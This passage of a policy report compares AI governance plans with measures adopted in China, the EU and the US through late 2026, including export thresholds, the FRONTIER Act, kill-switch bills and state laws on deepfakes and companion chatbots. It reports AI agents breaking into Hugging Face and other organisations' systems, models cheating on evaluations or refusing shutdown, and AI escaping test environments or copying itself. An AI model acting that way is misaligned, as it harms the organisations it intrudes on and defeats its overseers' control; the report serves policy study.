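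Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. It also recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and keeping the final decision with humans at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer also point to new warnings about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and about terrorists using AI to learn about weapons. But the document covers nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the main reason for binding rules.

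TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced. It focuses on AI agents and robots. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary, each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve high-risk actions. The framework sorts risks into five grades and discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down. Like version 1.0, it also lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. Chinese officials and the national-lead camp can therefore agree that AI is dangerous but mean almost opposite things by it.

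Some of this may soon bind companies. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

### The association and the companies' promises

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. The international network of safety institutes had left China out, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the association as a bid to join international discussions. Some of its member institutions test models themselves, but the association is not publicly known to test models for the government before release, and no rule requires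 companies to submit models to it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the association includes leading experts but faces obstacles in turning their ambition into influence.

In July 2025, the association hosted the launch of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* at a conference in Shanghai. A state-backed research academy and other institutions released the framework, which is the closest Chinese equivalent to a published safety plan. It builds on promises that an industry alliance published in December 2024, and adds commitments on international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI. The academy said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. Signing is voluntary. Unlike California's SB 53, no binding Chinese rule is known to require a developer to write a plan for catastrophic risks.

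### Labels, companions and an article on AI

The labelling measures came into force on 1 September 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry one label that people can notice and another hidden in the file's data for platforms to detect. A mandatory standard specifies how to apply both. The September 2024 framework had called for both kinds of label, but it probably didn't cause the measures, because the CAC published its own draft only five days later.

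Regulators have enforced these rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tighter enforcement in 2026 partly to the labelling requirements. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI among the apps punished. As far as anyone knows, American regulators have not yet enforced their transparency laws.

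On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding the law's first article on AI and raising fines for breaches of security duties. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article mainly commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethics rules and risk monitoring, and it sets no requirements for developers. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the change as part of a shift towards rules for particular sectors.

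Separate cybersecurity reporting rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, in some cases within an hour. An attack on an AI company's systems could qualify, but a model that deceived its developer without breaching a network probably would not.

The rules on human-like AI services, which cover companion chatbots, took effect about six and a half months after the public draft. The CAC opened the consultation on 27 December 2025 and issued the measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they came into force on 15 July. Providers must identify security risks to users, respond promptly and make it easy to leave a conversation, and they are liable if they don't comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

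### The missing AI law

China has no general AI law, and the government has not published a draft. Geopolitechs' *China's AI law recent developments* (2025) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, listed one as a bill in preparation in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, then dropped it in 2025. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but none of the 14 bills it intends to send to the legislature that year is an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In March the legislature's Standing Committee had promised only further research.

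Chinese legal scholars defend the delay. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* argues that because AI is used in industries with very different risks, lawmakers should regulate particular uses first and write a general law once they have learned from them. For example, under a draft of the Road Traffic Safety Law that lawmakers began reviewing in August 2026, the carmaker or importer would have to deal with any traffic violation that happened while a car was driving itself. The scholars also want to move algorithm registration and security assessments into statute eventually, which would make them harder to drop.

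### A compute threshold for exports

No Chinese rule imposes safety duties on models because of how much computation went into training them. The 2024 framework proposed registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no number.

A number appeared two years later, in a draft with a different purpose. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to transfer a model's core technology abroad if the model met any of three tests:

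- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or a similar measure.

The compute test matches the figure in Biden's order and SB 53, but no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it when the draft appeared. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models already exceeded the parameter limit. The gap arises because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, build large models that use only a small part of themselves for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 60 billion per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

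C ≈ 6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

It would meet the parameter test with only a seventh of the computation needed for the compute test.

Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, adds that the draft would completely ban exports of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. The ban would not cover technology already in the public domain. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). However, the draft controls only who abroad can obtain a model, so a developer that kept the same model in China would face no added requirements. The ministries are not known to have issued a final version by 4 December, though exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the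 announcement.

### How close the measures come to the plans

The last column of the table shows which camps had asked for a similar measure in print before China acted.

| Measure in the plans | Closest Chinese measure | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Camps that had asked before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing body | CnAISDA, February 2025 | Announced, with no power to demand models | None |
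| Licensing | Security assessment and filing, August 2023 | In force, mainly for content | None |
| Published safety plans | Safety commitments, July 2025 | Voluntary | Normal technology |
| Incident reporting | Cybersecurity incident rules, November 2025 | In force, not specific to AI | Normal technology |
| Compute thresholds | Draft export list, October 2026 | Proposed, with export registration in force | Halt |
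| Halt or cap on training | None | None | Halt, negotiated slowdown |

The most specific duties China has adopted since 2023 are its rules on labelling and AI companions, which no camp made one of its main requests. China has done least on the largest demands of the halt and slowdown camps. Both camps' plans need Beijing to accept limits on training, but since early 2026 the government has been pushing to bring AI into every industry.

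### Shared problems or borrowed ideas

Chinese regulators may have arrived at similar measures because they faced similar problems. The timing supports this explanation for the binding rules. China had an algorithm registry in 2022 and required labels on deepfakes from January 2023, so the chatbot and labelling measures extended its existing system. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), the article on AI followed requests from members of the Standing Committee, local governments and the public. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) explains that the companion rules were a response to worries about emotional dependence. Other countries had the same worries about such products.

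Ideas may also have travelled through summits and contacts between scientists. China signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, and ten months later the first framework described power-seeking, self-copying AI in terms Western safety researchers had used for years. The association debuted around a summit, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it an apparent response to the American and British institutes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio attended the Shanghai meeting that launched the companies' commitments. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an official explanation of version 2.0 of the framework, told China Daily that the update brought China further into line with international norms.

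The 10²⁶ figure is the best evidence of borrowing. Chinese officials had no technical reason to choose the same number as Biden, and the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice. But they took the number from American law, not from the halt camp's much stricter draft treaty, and none of these Chinese texts is known to cite a transition plan.

The frameworks are harder to attribute, because Chinese scientists were also giving warnings of their own. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council in July 2023, before the Bletchley summit, that AI could cause human extinction. The Communist Party also has its own reason to fear an AI that escapes human control, since such an AI would escape the party's control too.

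Borrowing is therefore most visible in advice, diplomacy and a draft, while China's binding rules mostly reflect its own concerns. The agent standard could be an exception if it becomes mandatory, but its origins may be no easier to trace, because by September 2026 Chinese regulators could learn about loss of control from the news. On 1 September, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a senior CAC official warned about models that bypass test environments and attack real systems.

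## Security requirements and federal bills after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two camps had already asked for better protection of AI models. After the break-in, many members of Congress also wanted stricter rules, and several wrote bills. As of 4 December, neither chamber is known to have voted on any of the main bills.

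### What the plans asked for

A model's weights are worth stealing because whoever copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect their weights from Chinese spies, and Plan A would keep the weights in guarded data centres. The protection a company needs depends on who is trying to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop.

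| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

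Nevo and colleagues thought no company could yet reach level 5. They expected it to take at least five years and to need help from the government's security agencies. Aschenbrenner expected China to make stealing superintelligence a national priority, so his plan needs level 5 or close to it.

The RAND levels cover protection against theft. Containment means keeping an AI agent inside the systems its developer has allowed it to use, and a company could be good at one and bad at the other. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems that can break out of their environment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat containment more as ordinary engineering, in which developers limit an agent's permissions, monitor it, and keep a way to turn it off. Plan A's data centres, with their very slow outside connections, would help contain a model as well as protect it from theft. These proposals are too different to count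 as one shared measure.

### What was binding by mid-2026

The US government had no security standard for frontier developers. Even Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, had only required companies to report how they protected their model weights.

The EU had the strongest rule. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. To meet this requirement, signatories of the Code of Practice must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and adopt measures to match. A March 2025 draft made RAND's security level 3 the minimum, but the final text lets companies set their own goal as long as it covers those attackers. A company doesn't have to protect a model that is weaker than one anyone can already download.

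The Code also requires signatories to guard against a model that copies out its own weights or commits sabotage, for instance by running it in an isolated environment. This is probably the closest any of these texts comes to a containment rule.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but not to reach any particular level of security. New York and Illinois will have similar rules from 2027.

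The developers' own policies were in some ways more specific than the laws. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels and recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It also says such precautions do much less good if only some companies take them, which is a fair argument for a legal minimum. Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but said the measures were not intended to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

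### The incidents and their political effect

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, and in September it reported a fourth case. By mid-September Meta had made a similar disclosure. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said later that month that its agents had also probed American government websites, and it paused training of its latest models.

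Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face case. On 15 September, ten House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, asked House leaders to pass AI safeguards quickly. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they complained that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing what its model had done. They also wrote that Congress could not rely on companies choosing which incidents to make public.

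The existing laws had large gaps in incident reporting. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a seriously dangerous way. The EU's Code is stricter and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Two days later, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax." He argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call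 for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports.

House Speaker Mike Johnson also saw no need to hurry. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes him as saying that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI. More than 100 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess before the midterm elections and hold a vote, but he instead cancelled a day of votes, and the House went home early.

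The administration already opposed binding rules before the incidents, including those in bills by Republicans. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who has since won a seat in that Senate. The bill resembled SB 53 but also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, and it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

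### Voluntary answers

In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models and asked companies about their security practices. It has not announced an order or a fine since.

The United States responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Two weeks earlier, he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court.

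The Accord is still voluntary, like the promises of July 2023, but it adds a promise of outside audits. As with the June testing scheme, companies may hesitate to anger the president by backing out, but that depends on how much he cares about audits.

Trump also discussed AI with Xi Jinping. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, with another exchange due by November.

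This is a very small first step by the standards of the halt and slowdown camps, because it provides for talks and a way to report trouble but not for limits or inspections. It could still be useful if an agent from one country broke into systems in the other.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, began before the incidents. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026, covering safety, jobs, cybersecurity and research. They then split the bill, which would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the science committee approved eleven bills carrying most of the package in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

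The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The table compares its rules with the June draft's, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Two tiers, set by revenue and AI spending |
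| Audits | Licensed organisations check compliance and whether safeguards are adequate | Annual compliance audit, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |
| Security of weights | Companies publish their practices, and a federal watchdog studies whether protection is sufficient | Companies publish their practices, which must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
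| Emergency orders | None | Commerce Department can suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblowers | Protected against retaliation | No section on them |
| State laws | None aimed at AI development, for three years | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |

The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements may be the most important change for security. State law lets a company decide how well to protect its weights, then requires it to do what it said it would. Under the bill, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including their sections on protecting weights. The official could in theory choose one of RAND's security levels, but the bill specifies none, so a reluctant administration could set the minimum very low.

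The bill would fill much of the gap in SB 53's rules on incident reporting. It would make companies report unauthorised access to their weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets loss of control to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. That seems a reasonable reading, but the bill doesn't define the term. The 72-hour reporting period would start only when a company had good reason to believe there had been an incident, so the rule couldn't have made OpenAI discover its agents' role any sooner.

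The auditors would have some protection from pressure, because neither an auditor nor the company it checks could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. But the company would still choose and pay its auditor. According to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the licensed assessors of the largest developers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. They could lose their licences for bad work, but that might worry them less than a lawsuit would.

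### The emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model if the secretary first found that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control.

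A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. An assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

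This is the closest any bipartisan American bill has come to what the halt camp wants, because it would let the government stop work on a model before its release. But the power is much narrower than licensing. A company could build any model it liked until the secretary acted, and the secretary would have to show that the danger was both very large and imminent. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have qualified by itself, so the Commerce Department would have had to argue that the same agents could soon do far more damage.

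The emergency power is also of little use if the secretary doesn't believe there is an emergency. Howard Lutnick has held the post under a president who considers AI risk a hoax, and he approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China.

### Preemption in the two bills

The June draft would have blocked any state law aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models. States could still have regulated the use of AI, and general laws would have continued to apply. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law on disclosing training data, as well as the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

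According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the preemption clause. A group of House members including the Democrat Ted Lieu, who had led an AI task force with Obernolte, said the draft could not serve as a basis for talks. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected, predicting that companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. A safety advocacy group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

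The July bill narrowed the clause. It would override state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, which are the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. The sponsors' summary gives no end date for the override, so the states that had acted on frontier AI would permanently lose some of their power over it, in return for a federal law stricter than theirs in several ways.

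### Kill switches and a ban on superintelligence

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies with advanced AI systems to be able to suspend them or shut them down, including by cutting off users' access. SB 1047 contained a similar requirement.

A kill switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents in July, but it didn't know what they were doing. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, focuses more on this problem. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on tracking AI agents, identifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

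On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most drastic proposal, a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, along with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. Advocates of a halt had been asking for this since 2024.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence very broadly. According to WLRN, their summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, whereas the halt camp usually means AI much smarter than people. Their ban might therefore cover AI that only equalled a good professional at most mental work. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by mid-September, so it had not yet reached the proposed stage.

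### After the midterms

In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. At least one new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, had called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, which could lead to more state AI laws whatever Congress does.

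Despite their large majorities, Democrats will need Republican votes to make law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which would take at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. From January, Democrats will control which bills get hearings and votes, and they can make officials and executives testify. They have yet to agree on who would lead this work. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

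Trahan soon took advantage of the new situation with a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, released on 19 November. It would keep state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal law, Broadband Breakfast reports. It would also expand incident reporting. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Until the full text appears, it won't be clear who would decide whether a state law was more protective. That decision could be difficult for a law with stricter audits but weaker penalties.

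The same day, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran. The caucus is an informal group of members with no power over legislation, but it plans to help write bills and to bring developers, experts and officials together when an AI system causes an incident. Whitesides cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in his announcement (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which is more than one might expect given the White House's position, but far short of the 31 needed to override a veto.

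### Liccardo's prediction

On 17 September Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that both the large AI developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. He thought this part of the debate could move quickly. At the same event, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the pieces of his package could form a single bill for a floor vote in December.

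Eleven weeks later, there is no public sign of a hearing or a vote on the FRONTIER Act in either chamber. The best-known AI hearing since the election, with Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December, was about chips. With a month left before the bill lapses, Trahan and Obernolte no longer agree on what it should contain.

Liccardo was right that the two sides overlapped. Twelve days after he spoke, six companies promised the president that they would have outside auditors, and Illinois had made audits compulsory in July. Federal legislation has not moved quickly, partly because the House was away for most of the period. Johnson and Trump were also in no hurry, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had noted in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

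But the agreement was incomplete. Many developers want federal disclosure and audit rules partly because those rules would replace the state ones. If the federal law only sets a minimum, companies take on new federal duties and must still meet stricter state ones. Safety advocates and state officials worry instead that a weak federal law would override stronger state laws. Both sides can therefore sincerely support audits and still oppose the same bill. Trahan's revision makes the bill easier for state officials to accept and harder for the industry, and probably for Obernolte.

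## AI laws that passed though the plans barely mention them, 2023–2026

While the federal bills on frontier developers remained in committee, American states passed hundreds of AI laws on other subjects. Most covered subjects the transition plans barely mention, such as fake nude images, chatbots that befriend children, and software that denies insurance claims. These laws are the comparison group for the measures that rival plans agreed on.

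### Counting the laws

MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for its clients, uses a very broad definition of "AI-related" in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). The definition includes study committees, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The first three rows of the table use the firm's figures, from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* for 2023 and *2025 State of State AI Policy* for 2024 and 2025.

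| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | No comparable total |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by 1 July |

The figures for 2026 come from other trackers. The bill count is from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. The law count is from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) by Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University. His centre had counted 121 laws by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year, so the states were slightly behind their earlier pace. Counts differ a lot between trackers, and *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number of new laws in 2025 at only about 100.

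About 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025 became law. That is close to normal, as states enact fewer than 15% of their bills on average, according to MultiState. Of the 144 new laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 28 put duties on companies that build or use AI, 22 covered only the government's own use of AI, and 27 imposed no duties.

Only two of the 144 (about 1.4%), SB 53 and the RAISE Act, regulate frontier developers. The share was zero in 2024, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the first half of 2026, the only addition was a Connecticut provision protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers. Illinois' audit law came a few days too late for the July count.

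Companion chatbots were the most active area of 2026, with 14 new laws by July. At least six other laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. In his December 2025 order, Trump had named child safety as a subject that federal law should leave to the states. Brennen thinks this may have encouraged legislators, though he expects they would have taken up the subject anyway.

### Sexual deepfakes

The main federal law on deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

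The Senate passed the act without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for it, as did the first lady, Melania Trump. Meta, Google and Microsoft supported it. Civil liberties groups objected that people could use the removal process against lawful images they disliked, because the act has no penalty for false requests. Three days after President Trump signed it, the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Many members who supported the act evidently did not want AI laws in general.

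The act punishes whoever publishes an image and places duties on the site that hosts it, but not on the company whose model produced it. The European Union has gone further by banning AI systems that generate such images, and its ban started to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material.

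Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, said he had decided to target the technology because reprimanding platforms had not been enough. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had contributed to millions of sexual images of people who had not consented. A German think tank had linked 50 members of the Parliament to pornographic deepfakes, so some legislators were also victims.

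The maximum fine for breaking the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For developers that neglect their duties on systemic risk, the top rate is 3%. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and imposed no penalties, so the ban itself has not yet been enforced.

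### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots designed for continuing, humanlike relationships, and exempts customer service bots and most characters in video games. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

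Parents whose children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots pressed for such laws. One of the best-known cases is Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Both bills responded to the same deaths and the same parents' anger, so the difference in how much they demanded of companies probably mattered.

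California soon strengthened the mild law. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Wiener had to remove a similar audit requirement from SB 53.

New York followed on 28 October with a law that bans about a dozen chatbot behaviours towards children, such as claiming to have emotions, flattering them or encouraging them to keep secrets. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). A policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* thought it might be hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from forbidden behaviour.

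Brennen found that eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026. Republican bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental supervision.

### Dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The state's union federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, objecting that its definitions were too broad and its standards undefined. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier as too sweeping.

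An employer can keep its software and add a manager to the decision. How much that protects workers depends on whether the manager considers the case or just approves the software's recommendation. Employers bear most of the cost, and the companies that train large models bear very little. SB 947 came in a session in which Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills he received, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026).

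### Political deepfakes in court

In July 2024 Musk shared a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws against them. AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive content about candidates near an election and required parodies to carry a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

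Christopher Kohls, who had made the video, sued. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks, then struck down both laws in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, even when it is false. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

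Laws on election deepfakes passed as easily as those on sexual deepfakes and burdened AI developers just as little. But the courts protect a fake speech by a candidate much more than a fake nude of a schoolgirl. Legislators' enthusiasm therefore predicted quite well whether a law would pass, but not whether it would survive in court.

### What the laws had in common

The laws that survived mostly addressed harms to people whom legislators could name, and who could testify or whose parents could. No victim of an AI that escaped human control can yet do the same. The public was also angry about these harms, as the near-unanimous votes in Congress suggest, and opinion studies may help measure that anger. The laws also required little of the largest AI developers at first. Most of the burden fell on people who misused AI, on websites, or on employers.

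This explanation is based on laws that had already passed, so it should be tested against a case that could contradict it. Colorado's law against discrimination by AI is one such case, because the law was expensive for business and the victims of the discrimination were hard to identify.

### Colorado's law before and after

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first general state law on AI used in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, argued that many such systems had biases "baked in," according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The law would have required companies using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's effects every year.

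People who are refused a flat rarely learn that software scored their application, let alone that it scored certain groups unfairly. The costs of Colorado's law were much easier to see. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), many technology companies warned that the law would make firms avoid doing business in the state.

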